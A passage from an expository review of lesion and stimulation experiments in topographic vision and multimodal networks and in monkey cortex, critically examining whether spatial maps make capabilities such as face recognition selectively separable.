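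On the other hand, Blauch and colleagues had set the strength of the wiring cost to give the most orderly map, so the spillover is not a sign of a poorly organised sheet. (Anyone repeating the experiment should note that the paper gives this strength as 0.05 in its methods and 0.5 in its results.)

The ITN lesions can't show that the map made the deficits selective. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes selective deficits after silencing similarly tuned units, regardless of their location in a model. The obvious controls would be the ITN variants without constraints on connection sign, which developed only weak maps. The recurrent variant was about as accurate as the main network, so silencing its units in order of selectivity would be a fair comparison.

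The ITN's vulnerability depends on what is removed as well as how much. When Blauch and colleagues deleted the weakest 99% of the connections within the three areas and from there to the output units, accuracy barely fell, because the strongest 1% carried nearly all of the useful signal. A disc lesion that removes 20% of the units takes out strong and weak connections alike, and it severely impairs performance on the domain at its centre.

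### Silencing a quarter of the All-TNN's units

The All-TNN experiment starts from the edges that units in the first layer detect. Lu and colleagues presented striped patterns at eight angles and recorded the angle that each unit preferred. They then moved a window of 8 × 8 units across the sheet and calculated the entropy of the preferred angles inside it, a standard measure of diversity:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

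Here pᵢ is the share of units in the window that prefer angle i. The entropy is 0 if all the units prefer the same angle, 0.69 if they are evenly split between two angles, and 2.08 if they are evenly spread over all eight.

Diversity was highest in the centre of the sheet and fell towards the edges, more steeply in networks with a stronger smoothness loss. Nothing in the architecture favours the centre, and the smoothness loss treats opposite edges as neighbours, so no unit is closer to a border than any other. Lu and colleagues infer that the pattern comes from the photographs, which tend to have their most useful information in the middle. The network develops varied detectors in the centre of the sheet and satisfies the smoothness loss by making the outer units alike.

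Lu and colleagues then silenced either the 25% of units with the highest entropy or the 25% with the lowest. These lesions follow the diversity map rather than a drawn outline, but in the smoother networks they roughly form a central patch and an outer border. They tested five separately trained networks for each strength of the smoothness loss, α, and five locally connected controls, which are the same network with α = 0. The table gives the average accuracy on 565 object categories, with the chance-corrected drop in accuracy in brackets.

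| Network | Intact | Most diverse 25% silenced | Least diverse 25% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 0.345 | 0.211 (39%) | 0.305 (12%) |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 0.359 | 0.102 (72%) | 0.291 (19%) |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 0.357 | 0.101 (72%) | 0.245 (32%) |
| Locally connected control | 0.370 | 0.321 (13%) | 0.257 (31%) |
| All-TNN, α = 10, shifted images | 0.250 | 0.035 (87%) | 0.221 (12%) |

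At α = 10, one lesion removed nearly three-quarters of the network's performance, while another of the same size removed less than a fifth. This is strong evidence that the location of a lesion matters, and the difference held at every value of α. Lu and colleagues conclude that smoothness reliably indicates which units can be safely lesioned, but only in All-TNNs. "Safely" is too strong, because at α = 100, silencing the least diverse units reduced the network's performance by almost a third, about as much as the more harmful of the two lesions in the control.

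It is also surprising that the smoothest network tolerated the loss of its uniform regions less well. This may be because many windows have near-zero entropy when most of the sheet is uniform, so picking the lowest 25% no longer singles out the least useful units.

The control showed the reverse, with more than twice as much damage from silencing its less diverse units as from silencing its more diverse ones. Since entropy is almost constant across the control's sheet, one would expect the two lesions to have about the same effect. The small differences in entropy must therefore have coincided with something else that mattered, perhaps position. If the slightly less diverse windows tended to lie near the centre, silencing them would have removed the units that respond to the main object. Like the All-TNN, the control is more active in the centre than at the edges, though the contrast is weaker.

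### Diverse tuning or the middle of the picture?

Lu and colleagues tested whether the layer's periphery was special in itself. They shifted every training image 30 pixels down and to the right, a fifth of the image's width, and filled the gap with zeros. The region of diverse tuning moved the same way. Lesions guided by the new map had the same kind of effect as before, and lesioning the most diverse units had an even larger effect. The test used a single network, whose accuracy before lesioning was lower, but it rules out the idea that units near the edge of the sheet are unimportant because of their position.

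The check does not show whether the network fails because it has lost its diverse detectors or because the informative part of the image is missing, since shifting the photographs moves both together. Each first-layer unit receives input from only a small part of the image, so silencing all the units in one place is much like covering that part. Silencing the same central positions in the locally connected control would help to separate the two explanations. If the control failed just as badly, the main cause would be the missing part of the image.

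For the same reason, the small loss from the outer lesion isn't direct evidence that those units are redundant copies of one another. The loss may be small because the edges of photographs contain little information useful for the task. To measure redundancy, one could silence every second unit within a uniform region. If accuracy hardly changed but then fell when the remaining units were silenced too, the units were substitutes for each other.

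The size of these effects also depends on details of the networks. In a 2023 version of the study, Lu and colleagues silenced 50% of the units, and the damage was milder than in the published study, where they silenced 25%. The 2023 All-TNN kept 91% of its accuracy after they silenced the less diverse half and 58% after they silenced the more diverse half. The smaller lesions in the published study left the α = 10 networks with 81% and 28%. The two lesions did equal damage to the 2023 controls, whereas the published controls showed the reverse of the All-TNN pattern. Silencing the more diverse region did more damage in every All-TNN, but the percentages from one version don't apply to the other.

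Because accuracy is averaged over 565 categories, the experiment shows which regions matter for overall accuracy, but not which capability depends on which region. The central lesion might have impaired every category equally, or spared objects that are recognisable from their surroundings. Position on the first sheet corresponds to position in the image, so a lesion there is more like a blind spot than a loss of face recognition, and even a breakdown by category would mainly reflect where each object usually appears in a photograph.

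### Lesions and stimulation in later layers

The last layer of the All-TNN is a better place to look for category-specific deficits, because every unit there can respond to any part of the image and the sheet has clusters for faces, tools and places. Lu and colleagues suggest lesioning the face-selective units in the later layers to model brain damage, or the temporary disruption caused by magnetic pulses to the scalp. There are five networks at each strength of the smoothness loss, so applying the ITN's disc lesions to them could test whether a smoother map makes the deficits more specific.

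The selectivity measure should include the sign of the difference between a unit's responses to faces and to other categories. Lu and colleagues use a version of d′ that ignores the sign, so a unit that faces suppress can score as high as one that faces excite. Silencing a suppressed unit would do little to its response to faces, which was already low, but would change its response to tools and places. Silencing a "face region" chosen with this score could therefore cause collateral damage simply because the region includes such units.

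Other researchers have used topographic vision models to predict the effects of adding activity at one site instead of removing it. In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) added modules to the TDANN that translate an intervention in the cortex into a change in the model's activity. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes a similar approach that also uses the model to select a stimulation site, then maps that site from the model's sheet to a location in a monkey's brain. In two macaques performing a visual recognition task, this stimulation significantly changed the animals' choices, and the model's predictions for each site correlated strongly with their behaviour.

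This is good evidence that positions on a topographic sheet can correspond to functionally meaningful places in the cortex, which a resemblance between two selectivity maps could not establish. But only silencing a site can show whether it is necessary. Stimulating a site can push an animal towards seeing a face even if the animal could recognise faces perfectly well without that site, because other patches do the same job.

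## Why did Topo-Omni lose face recognition almost completely?

When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed Topo-Omni's most face-selective units, the model almost completely stopped recognising faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Comparable lesions of the ITN had impaired every kind of recognition to some degree. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units by selectivity, shifted their activity instead of silencing them, and tested the model only on naming broad categories. Each of these choices can make a deficit look sharper than it would if they had cut out a region.

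### One sheet for the whole model

The original model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, has a 32-layer vision encoder and a 32-layer audio encoder, which both pass their output to a 36-layer language module. AlKhamissi and colleagues arranged each layer's activations as a rectangular strip and laid the strips end to end in order of depth. The vision and audio strips sit side by side, with the language strips above them.

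Position along one axis of this sheet therefore corresponds to the stage of processing. All of a layer's activity passes through its strip, so silencing a whole strip in the vision encoder would block all the information the model receives from an image. A wide disc would do some of this general damage wherever it was centred, which makes a focal lesion harder to interpret here than in the ITN, where each area has its own sheet.

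To train Topo-Omni, AlKhamissi and colleagues had the original model describe 4,364 videos. Topo-Omni learned to reproduce these descriptions, which kept its behaviour close to the original model's, while also reducing the spatial loss, which had a weight of α = 20. At each training step, they computed that loss in 100 randomly placed neighbourhoods, some of which crossed the borders between vision, audio and language.

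The route through the sheet is simple to write down. Let h be the list of a layer's activations, W the learned square matrix that maps them onto the sheet, and W⁺ the matrix that maps them back:

h → Wh → W⁺Wh = h

The last step holds if W is invertible. The detour through the sheet then changes nothing by itself, and the sheet represents the same activity in new coordinates. Training can therefore reduce the spatial loss partly by finding better coordinates, without changing what the model computes.

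### Suppressing and driving the face units

The face direction v is the units' average activations for faces minus their average activations for everything else. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted it from Contrastive Activation Addition, a technique for steering language models. Adding λv to the chosen units' activations suppresses the face category if λ is negative and promotes it if λ is positive.

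Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder brought face recognition close to zero but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects mostly intact. Suppressing body-, scene- or object-selective units reduced face recognition only modestly. AlKhamissi and colleagues show these results in charts and don't state the percentages in the text.

For the driving experiment, AlKhamissi and colleagues varied the share of units pushed towards "face" from 5% to 30%. At 15%, the model reported a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving the body, scene and object regions had similar but much weaker effects. They conclude that the face units are necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces.

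The results show that later layers use these units, because otherwise shifting them would not have changed the answers. It is less certain whether the model needs them to recognise a face.

### What subtracting a direction removes

With the intervention included, the route through the sheet becomes

h → W⁺(Wh + λv) = h + λW⁺v

The added term is the same for every image, so suppression subtracts one fixed list of numbers from the layer's activity. Anyone could do the same to a model without a sheet.

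The effect on a single unit shows how this differs from silencing. Suppose the unit's average activation is 5.8 for faces, 5.4 for hands, 4.9 for kitchens and 4.7 for hammers. The last three average 5.0, so the unit's component of the face direction is 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8.

| Intervention | Faces | Hands | Kitchens | Hammers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
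| Set to the unit's average | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Face direction subtracted | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

If the model also relies on this unit to tell hands from kitchens, setting the unit to zero or to its average can reveal damage to that ability that subtracting a direction would not. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes total ablation, which includes setting a component to zero or to its average, from partial ablation, which can leave some information about the input in place. By that definition, subtracting a direction is close to the most partial ablation possible.

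A shift can still make face recognition collapse by biasing the model against answering "face". Suppose the later layers add up the units' activity into a face score, which averages 8 for face images and 2 for other images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model answers "face" if the score is above 5, so it recognises 99.9% of faces. If the targeted units supply the whole difference between the groups, subtracting the face direction once lowers every score by 6. Face images now average 2, and the model recognises 0.1% of them. Other images average −4, so the model is even less likely to mistake them for faces.

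The two groups of images are still six points apart, so moving the cut-off from 5 to −1 would restore the original performance, even though the deficit looks perfectly sharp. The intervention itself loses no information, because adding the direction back would undo it exactly. Topo-Omni's later layers are more complicated than a sum and a cut-off, however, and they may turn the shift into a real loss of information.

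An accuracy near zero hints at such a bias. If the model had to choose among four categories, random guessing would still get about a quarter of the faces right. A fall from 95% to 2%, for example, would be a loss of 133% after correcting for chance. But a model with no information about faces could also score zero by always giving a default answer, such as "object", so the low score doesn't show whether the model lost that information or only became biased. Training a new classifier on the shifted activity in later layers would show whether they still distinguish faces from everything else.

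Driving is the same manipulation as lesioning, with the sign reversed. In the example, adding 6 to every score would make the model classify 99.9% of the other images as faces. The two experiments therefore support each other less than separate tests of necessity and sufficiency would.

The result also depends on the strength of the shift. In the example, units that supplied only half of the difference between the groups could cause the same collapse if λ were −2 instead of −1. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe λ as adjustable but don't give its value in their methods. The shift may also be stronger than λ alone would make it, because each transformer layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. A shift in one layer therefore largely persists into the next, and the shifts accumulate if the targeted units are in several layers.

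### Zero, the average, or something else

Silencing the units outright would be a stricter test, but the result would depend on the value that replaces their activity. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in convolutional networks trained on small photographs, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activity.

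Researchers usually expect zeroing activations to damage transformers more than replacing activations with averages. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the model had to keep more components to perform well when the others were zeroed than when they were averaged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zeroing experiments on language models, using averages instead of zeros, to check that the findings hold.

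The same region could appear sharply specialised under one lesioning method and only mildly specialised under another. Replacing activations with values far outside their normal range disturbs later layers and can impair recognition of every category, which makes the difference between faces and other categories look smaller. Subtracting a direction mostly affects the answer "face", which makes the difference look larger. For Topo-Omni, which is built from transformers, setting the units to their average activations would be the more informative test, ideally with zeroing as a check.

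### The most selective tenth of a region

The targeted units were a small part of the face region. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe them in their results as the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder, and in their methods as the top 10% of units within the region that the localizer identified. If that is the region of 339 units in their localizer analysis, they shifted the activity of only about 34 units and left the other roughly 305 unchanged, apart from any indirect effects.

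Choosing units by selectivity tends to reduce collateral damage, because a disc would include the region's less selective units, which are the most likely to also help with other categories. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the clean result to the compact clusters, which they say keep units belonging to other categories out of the target. However, ranking by selectivity also keeps such units out, wherever they are on the sheet, but it can't explain the whole difference from the ITN, where even selectivity-ordered lesions impaired the other domains.

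It isn't surprising that so few units could have such a large effect, even though each is only weakly selective. If each unit had a d′ of 0.36 and the units varied independently, the combined d′ of 34 units would be 0.36 × √34, or about 2.1. Neighbours on a topographic sheet vary together, so the real figure would be lower for units of that selectivity, but these 34 were the most selective in the region. Shifting many weak signals together can change the model's answer even if each unit moves by less than its normal variation.

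AlKhamissi and colleagues say that face recognition doesn't depend on category-selective units elsewhere on the sheet. Their experiment supports this for the body, scene and object regions. But when they applied the visual localizers to the whole sheet, selective regions also appeared in the language module. Suppressing any face-selective units there, while leaving the vision encoder intact, would show whether face recognition also depends on them.

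### An easy question hides damage

The ITN had to identify individual people, but Topo-Omni only had to recognise that an image showed a face. AlKhamissi and colleagues call this "face identification". Broad categories usually differ by a wide margin, so a model can lose much of it before making many mistakes.

A lesion that halves the signal separating two options, relative to the noise, can reduce accuracy much more on a fine distinction than on a broad one. If the correct option originally wins by an average of four standard deviations, as it might for a kitchen against a hand, accuracy falls by about 2 percentage points, from almost 100% to 97.7%. If it originally wins by one standard deviation, as it might for two similar kitchens, accuracy falls by 15 points, from 84% to 69%.

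Because the task is easy, accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects could be "largely preserved" despite considerable collateral damage. Performance on an easy task should also be hard to abolish, so the collapse on faces would be impressive if the lesioned units had been silent. But a shift that makes "face" a less likely answer for every image can abolish performance even on an easy task. Asking the model to tell individual people apart, or to distinguish kinds of object, would test both the loss on faces and the preserved accuracy elsewhere more severely.

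### Weaker pushes on the other regions

The reverse test helps rule out the possibility that face recognition fails after any disturbance. In that test, suppressing the body region left face recognition nearly intact, even though AlKhamissi and colleagues found that this region responds to faces about as strongly as to bodies. A strong response to faces is therefore not enough to make a region matter for recognising them.

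But the test was probably weaker than the face suppression. The direction for each category is a difference between average activations, so in less selective regions it is smaller relative to the units' normal variation. The reported d′ is 0.36 for the face region, 0.21 for bodies and for scenes, and 0.14 for objects. With the same λ, the push on the object units would be about 40% as strong as on the face units. This could also help explain why driving the other regions had weaker effects.

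AlKhamissi and colleagues plot how suppressing the other regions affected face recognition, but not how it affected recognition of bodies, scenes and objects. If suppressing the scene region also left scene recognition intact, its lack of effect on face recognition would mean little. The suppression results therefore show a selective deficit with a useful comparison, but not a double dissociation.

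AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a suitable non-topographic control on the same videos without the spatial loss. Its selective units were similar in number and strength to Topo-Omni's, but scattered. Their appendix compares how the units cluster and respond in the two models, but they don't report suppressing or driving the control's units. This omission matters because Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found selective deficits after lesioning category-selective units in self-supervised image networks, so the spatial loss may have contributed nothing to Topo-Omni's deficits.

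### What compact clusters make possible

AlKhamissi and colleagues' main argument for the map is that it makes interventions spatially interpretable. An electrode or a magnetic pulse affects whatever tissue is nearby and can't target neurons by what they respond to. A model can imitate this only if its units have meaningful positions. AlKhamissi and colleagues propose using Topo-Omni to screen brain regions before experiments on people or animals.

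Related work supports this argument better than the face suppression does. Schrimpf and colleagues changed activity in a patch of a topographic vision network to simulate electrical stimulation and the suppression of tissue with light or a drug. The network reproduced the main qualitative result in all five comparisons with monkey experiments, but in only one when its units were placed at random.

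In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues use a simple rule for the spread of stimulation:

change in activity = peak change × e^(−d/L)

Here d is the distance from the electrode and L is a length that grows with the current. A unit at distance L receives 37% of the peak change and a unit at distance 2L receives 14%, regardless of which stimuli they respond to most. Simulated stimulation at the centre of a face region sometimes added face-like features to reconstructed images, in one case giving a cat a second face. Stimulation at sites with low face selectivity did not reliably add such features.

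The results in living monkeys were more mixed. In one experiment, the model's predictions correlated with the changes in both animals' choices (r = 0.58 and 0.53), but stimulation did not significantly shift the choices in the intended direction overall. In the other, with a single monkey, stimulation did significantly shift the choices that way, but the correlation was close to zero (r = 0.09).

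A spatial test of Topo-Omni would apply the same fading profile to suppression, replacing each unit's activity with a blend of its normal and average values. Moving the centre of that patch across the vision encoder would show whether face recognition is still the only ability that fails when the lesion includes the less selective units around the peak.

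## Are selective deficits possible without topography?

Selective deficits are possible without topography. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Jacob Prince, George Alvarez and Talia Konkle silenced the face-selective units of an ordinary image network, which does not arrange its units on a sheet or train with a spatial loss. Accuracy fell by 53 percentage points on the ten categories most affected. Silencing the scene-selective units did not reduce accuracy on those ten categories. This suggests that a map may determine where a function is located without making it easier to separate from other functions.

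### Selective units without a sheet

The network is an AlexNet, an older design with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Prince and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without the labels. Their training method, Barlow Twins, makes two distorted copies of each photograph and trains the network to produce the same list of numbers for both, while keeping the numbers in the list as uncorrelated as possible. This objective doesn't refer to faces or any other category. If anything, it discourages the correlated activity that a spatial loss encourages.

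The localizer was stricter than the ITN's. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to bodies, scenes, objects, words and scrambled images, with a separate test for each. Unlike in the ITN, a unit therefore could not be selective for more than one category. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained copy of the network, 14.6% were, but those units' preferences did not carry over to a new set of images.

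To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear readout to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The readout's five best guesses included the right category for 61.5% of images on average, and they counted these answers as correct. They then set every unit selective for one domain to zero in seven successive layers and tested again without retraining. As in the ITN, zero is an ordinary value for these units.

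### What the network stopped recognising

ImageNet has no category for faces, so the experiment could not measure a loss of face recognition directly. The face lesion most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects that often appear with people in photographs, such as seat belts and cradles. The body lesion mainly affected animals and clothing, and the scene lesion affected places and large objects. The word lesion impaired recognition of insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets.

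Prince and colleagues picked the ten worst-affected categories using half of the test images and measured the accuracy loss on the other half, so chance in the selection did not inflate the 53-point drop. After the scene lesion, accuracy on the same ten categories rose by 2.4 points. The contrasts were similar in the other domains.

Ten categories are only the extremes of 1,000, so Prince and colleagues also compared the lesions across the whole range by correlating the 1,000 losses from one lesion with the 1,000 losses from another. The correlation was −0.21 for faces and scenes, and 0.02 on average across all pairs of domains. Which categories one lesion harmed therefore tells us almost nothing about which ones another harmed. These correlations cannot rule out some general damage, though, because they do not depend on the average loss. They would be exactly the same if the face lesion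 had added five points to the loss in every category.

Silencing equal numbers of randomly chosen units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between categories. The selective deficits therefore depended on silencing units with similar preferences, not just on the number of units silenced.

The most informative result is that categories that had excited the face-selective units more in the intact network lost more accuracy after the lesion. Prince and colleagues averaged these units' activity for each category and found that it correlated with the change in accuracy at r = −0.61. The average correlation across the four domains was −0.57, and for random units it was close to zero.

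By the definitions used here, this is a graded deficit. Loss increases with activity across all 1,000 categories, with no cutoff between categories that need the face units and those that don't. Activity accounts for about 37% of the variation in loss (the squared correlation). Some of the rest may be a floor effect, since a category that the intact network recognises 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points.

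The correlation was almost as strong (−0.54) when the lesion included only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer, and it was −0.60 when the lesion was confined to the first fully connected layer. The second result is the clearest evidence that a map isn't needed, because a fully connected layer, unlike a convolutional one, has no spatial layout.

Silencing face units in the five convolutional layers also reduced the next layer's response to faces much more than its response to other images. Prince and colleagues conclude that training forms separable routes through the network for different kinds of content. They think this is partly because only positive activity passes from one layer to the next, so only the units that an image excites carry its signal forward. Transformers also pass on negative values, so a unit's activity might be a poorer guide to the damage caused by silencing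 it. Even so, AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers have used localizers to run similar ablations in ordinary language models.

### Units that predict the human face area

Whether a lesion causes a selective deficit depends on how the experimenter chooses the units to lesion. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle chose units by how well those units predict activity in the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. They used a standard AlexNet, trained with labels, and recordings from one person.

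Prince and colleagues fitted two formulas that predict the face area's activity from one layer of the network. The first could give each unit any weight, positive or negative. The second allowed only positive weights and pushed most of them to zero. Both predicted the response to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each formula, the researchers then silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights, about 41 of the layer's 4,096.

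The two lesions had very different effects, and their losses across the 1,000 categories had a correlation of only 0.149. The positive-only lesion impaired several categories whose photographs contain faces, such as trombones and balance beams. The other lesion impaired categories such as container ships and poles.

Negative weights probably explain the difference. A unit that responds to scenes can help predict activity in a face area, because the picture is more likely to show a face when the unit is inactive. Silencing such a unit impairs scene recognition. A unit's usefulness for predicting a face area is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it for faces. This was a single demonstration with one layer and one brain area, but the same caution applies to any topographic model supported mainly by its resemblance to brain recordings.

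### Topo-Omni with and without its map

Topo-Omni's selective units match those of its non-topographic control in number and strength, so the selectivity came from the original model, and the spatial loss only clustered the units. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured this clustering with a version of Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring units have similar values and near zero when values are scattered at random. They computed it within each "island", a connected patch of significantly selective units, and Topo-Omni scored higher than the control for every localizer.

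For human voices, the reported statistics imply 79 islands in Topo-Omni and 418 in the control. AlKhamissi and colleagues first blurred both maps to imitate a brain scanner, which merges some scattered units into small patches. Even in Topo-Omni, lesioning a disc over one voice island could leave dozens of others intact.

The difference between the models was much smaller for higher cognition, which here means understanding sentences, doing arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For reasoning about beliefs, no unit passed the usual threshold of p < 0.001, so AlKhamissi and colleagues relaxed it to 0.05. They suggest that the difference was smaller because they trained the sheet on video and sound but tested these abilities with text. If so, training the sheet on text might produce tighter clusters. For now, these abilities, which are the furthest from the senses, are the hardest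 to target with a focal lesion.

The map also seems to have changed very little about what the selective units encode. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the most selective 10% of units in each model to predict human brain responses to photographs. For one part of the fusiform face area, the correlation was 0.742 with the map and 0.740 without it, and the models differed significantly in only one of twelve brain areas. But Topo-Omni is a weak test of whether a spatial loss changes a network, because it started from an already trained model and its training tied its answers to the original's. A loss applied from the start of training has more opportunity to change what the units do.

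### What a position is worth

If someone shuffled the units of a trained ITN around their sheets, keeping every connection and its weight, a selectivity-ordered face lesion would silence the same units and cause the same deficit. Only the disc lesions would change, because they select units by position.

Once a network is trained, the positions of its units do not affect how separable a capability is. A spatial loss can improve separability only by changing the weights that training produces. Lesioning the ITN's units in order of selectivity, regardless of position, still caused milder deficits in the other domains, so its map had not produced fully separable functions either.

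Topography makes a lesion barely easier to specify for someone with access to the network's activations. Two coordinates and a radius define a disc, while a scattered lesion needs a list of units, but a yes-or-no list for 1,024 units takes up only 128 bytes. The experimenter also needs a localizer in both cases, because the coordinates do not show which region prefers faces.

Topography's advantage is much greater in a brain, because physical interventions affect whatever tissue is nearby. If face cells and scene cells were thoroughly mixed, such interventions could not silence one kind without the other, however separate their roles were. The TDANN's poor results with randomly placed units fit this argument. In software, topography mainly makes a lesion easier to describe and to compare with one in a brain.

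### Does the spatial loss also change the network?

Spatial losses can change what units do, but so far little evidence shows that they make capabilities easier to separate. The most direct evidence comes from Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet categories, penalising differences between neighbouring units' weights. They trained three networks at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

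For each of 20 categories, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units that the category activated most. They copied those units' activations from an image of the category into the network while it processed a different image, and measured how much the output scores changed. The ratio of this change to the change from copying 16 random units measures the chosen units' influence.

| Penalty strength | Influence relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units |
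|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

Random sets of 16 units would be 10.62 apart on average, so even at the highest strength the chosen units were far from forming a compact patch. At a strength of 0.1, their influence had already risen by a third, yet they were not significantly closer together than in the control. This suggests that the penalty changed the computation, and that the units did not gain influence by gathering in one place. Perhaps an ordinary penalty on large weights would have a similar effect.

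The result is also less certain than its main p-value (below 0.0001) suggests, because that test treats 60 combinations of category and network as independent, although each of the three networks contributes 20. A test on the networks' averages gave p = 0.082.

More influence does not imply more separability. Ranka and colleagues chose units by activity rather than selectivity, so some units may have been among the top 16 for many categories. Their measure of individual units' selectivity barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236. They also did not test whether changing the units for one category left the other categories unaffected, which a selective deficit requires.

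Ranka and colleagues report a second sign of change, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a layer's activity as a combination of features. At the highest penalty strength, the autoencoder used 11% fewer active features. The researchers concede that lower accuracy (59.6% against 61.2%) may explain part of this drop. The counts are also puzzling because they exceed 1,100 features at a time, when the autoencoder supposedly allows only 32.

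Truong and Hasson (2025) made a broader comparison in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, an earlier version of *Beyond topography*. They trained small networks, with 121 units on an 11 × 11 grid, to recognise handwritten digits or simple photographs. Some networks were penalised for differences between neighbouring units' weights, others for differences between neighbouring units' activity, and the controls for neither.

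Both penalties changed the units' tuning. In the digit networks, about 20% of the control's units responded to a rotating wedge in a pattern that repeated every quarter turn, compared with more than 30% under the weight penalty. But the activity penalty produced no smooth map, because the networks satisfied it by making some pairs of neighbouring units almost identical. A change in tuning is therefore not evidence that a map has formed or that it has any function.

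Truong and Hasson also measured the layer's effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along the i-th independent direction of the layer's activity. The result is 10 if ten directions share the variation equally, and 1 if one direction has all of it. This number generally fell as the spatial penalty grew stronger, although with the weakest penalty it was higher than in the controls. With fewer dimensions, different capabilities have fewer separate directions to use, so a strong spatial penalty might even make them harder to separate.

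Networks with the weight penalty also lost less accuracy than the controls when Truong and Hasson added random noise to the connections leaving the grid. This makes sense if neighbouring units are near-copies, because the errors in their connections would partly cancel out. But adding noise to every connection is very different from removing a whole neighbourhood.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in robustness to neuron removal between two kinds of network that recognised spoken digits using brief pulses, or spikes. One kind learned where to place its neurons, with the distance between two neurons setting the delay of the signal between them, while the other learned each delay freely.

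The finding has limited bearing on topographic networks, because the networks tested had only 128 hidden neurons and no loss that made neighbours respond alike. It also concerns overall accuracy, and two networks can be equally robust overall while one loses its abilities much more selectively. Mészáros and colleagues did find that removing the longest 5% to 30% of connections harmed the spatial networks less, but removing connections at random, or starting with the weakest, affected both kinds of network about equally.

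## Do focal inactivations in brains give the same pattern?

Focal inactivations in monkeys give a pattern much like the ITN's. The losses depend on which piece of cortex the experimenter silences, neighbouring sites produce similar losses, and no ability disappears completely. The best evidence comes from Rajalingham and DiCarlo's *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT* (2019). They injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, at 25 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys and measured how well the animals could tell objects apart. None of the tasks involved faces, so the results are better evidence about maps in general than about face regions.

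### Twenty-five injections

Each injection strongly suppressed activity in a volume about 2.5 mm across. Rajalingham and DiCarlo chose sites on the underside of the inferior temporal cortex without regard to the selectivity of the neurons there, whereas Blauch and colleagues centred the ITN's discs on selectivity peaks.

In each trial, a monkey saw a computer-generated image of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had seen. The five objects were a bear, an elephant, a dog, a plane and a chair, shown from unpredictable viewpoints. Rajalingham and DiCarlo used six of the ten possible pairings for 17 injections and all ten for the other eight. They compared each session under the drug with the average of the sessions before and after it.

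They measured performance with d′, which here describes how well the animal tells two objects apart rather than how selective a unit is. For an animal with no bias towards either answer, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and 2 means 84% correct.

| Trials included | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|
| All pairings, all images | −0.20 |
| Object on the side of view opposite the injection | −0.26 |
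| Object on the same side as the injection | −0.17 |
| Most affected pairing at each site | −0.44 |
| Least affected pairing at each site | −0.06 |

For the last two rows, Rajalingham and DiCarlo used the same safeguard as Prince and colleagues. They identified the most and least affected pairings in half of the trials and measured the losses in the other half. If anything, this method understates the contrast, because noise in the first half will sometimes have led them to pick the wrong pairing.

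The losses are small. For a monkey that starts with a d′ of 2, the average loss of 0.2 lowers accuracy from 84% to about 82%, and a loss of 0.44 lowers it to about 78%. After correction for chance, the drop to 78% is a loss of 17%, whereas silencing the most diverse quarter of the first layer in the α = 10 All-TNNs caused a loss of 72%. But each injection silenced only a tiny part of one hemisphere and left the other working. The objects appeared near the centre of gaze, and the loss was larger when they were on the side that the injected hemisphere mainly handles.

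The least affected pairings showed no significant loss, but with a standard error of 0.08, the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.10, which includes the average loss over all pairings. The results are therefore consistent with both no loss in these pairings and a mild loss in all pairings.

### How selective were the deficits?

Rajalingham and DiCarlo measured how unevenly the loss was spread with a sparsity index, which is 0 if every pairing suffers equally and 1 if only one suffers. The index averaged 0.71 over the 25 sites. Noise alone makes a set of losses look uneven, so they simulated deficits with the same noise and varied the share of pairings affected. The measured average matched simulations in which about a quarter of the pairings were affected. It was significantly higher than in simulations of a uniform deficit and significantly lower than in simulations of a deficit in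 a tenth of the pairings.

The figure of a quarter is an equivalent calculated from an index, not a count of impaired pairings, so one large loss with several small ones could give much the same figure as two moderate losses with the rest untouched. The pairings also overlap, since a site that helps the monkey recognise chairs could matter for both "chair or dog" and "chair or plane". By the definitions used here, these deficits are closer to graded than sharp, because the monkey kept most of its performance on even the most affected pairing.

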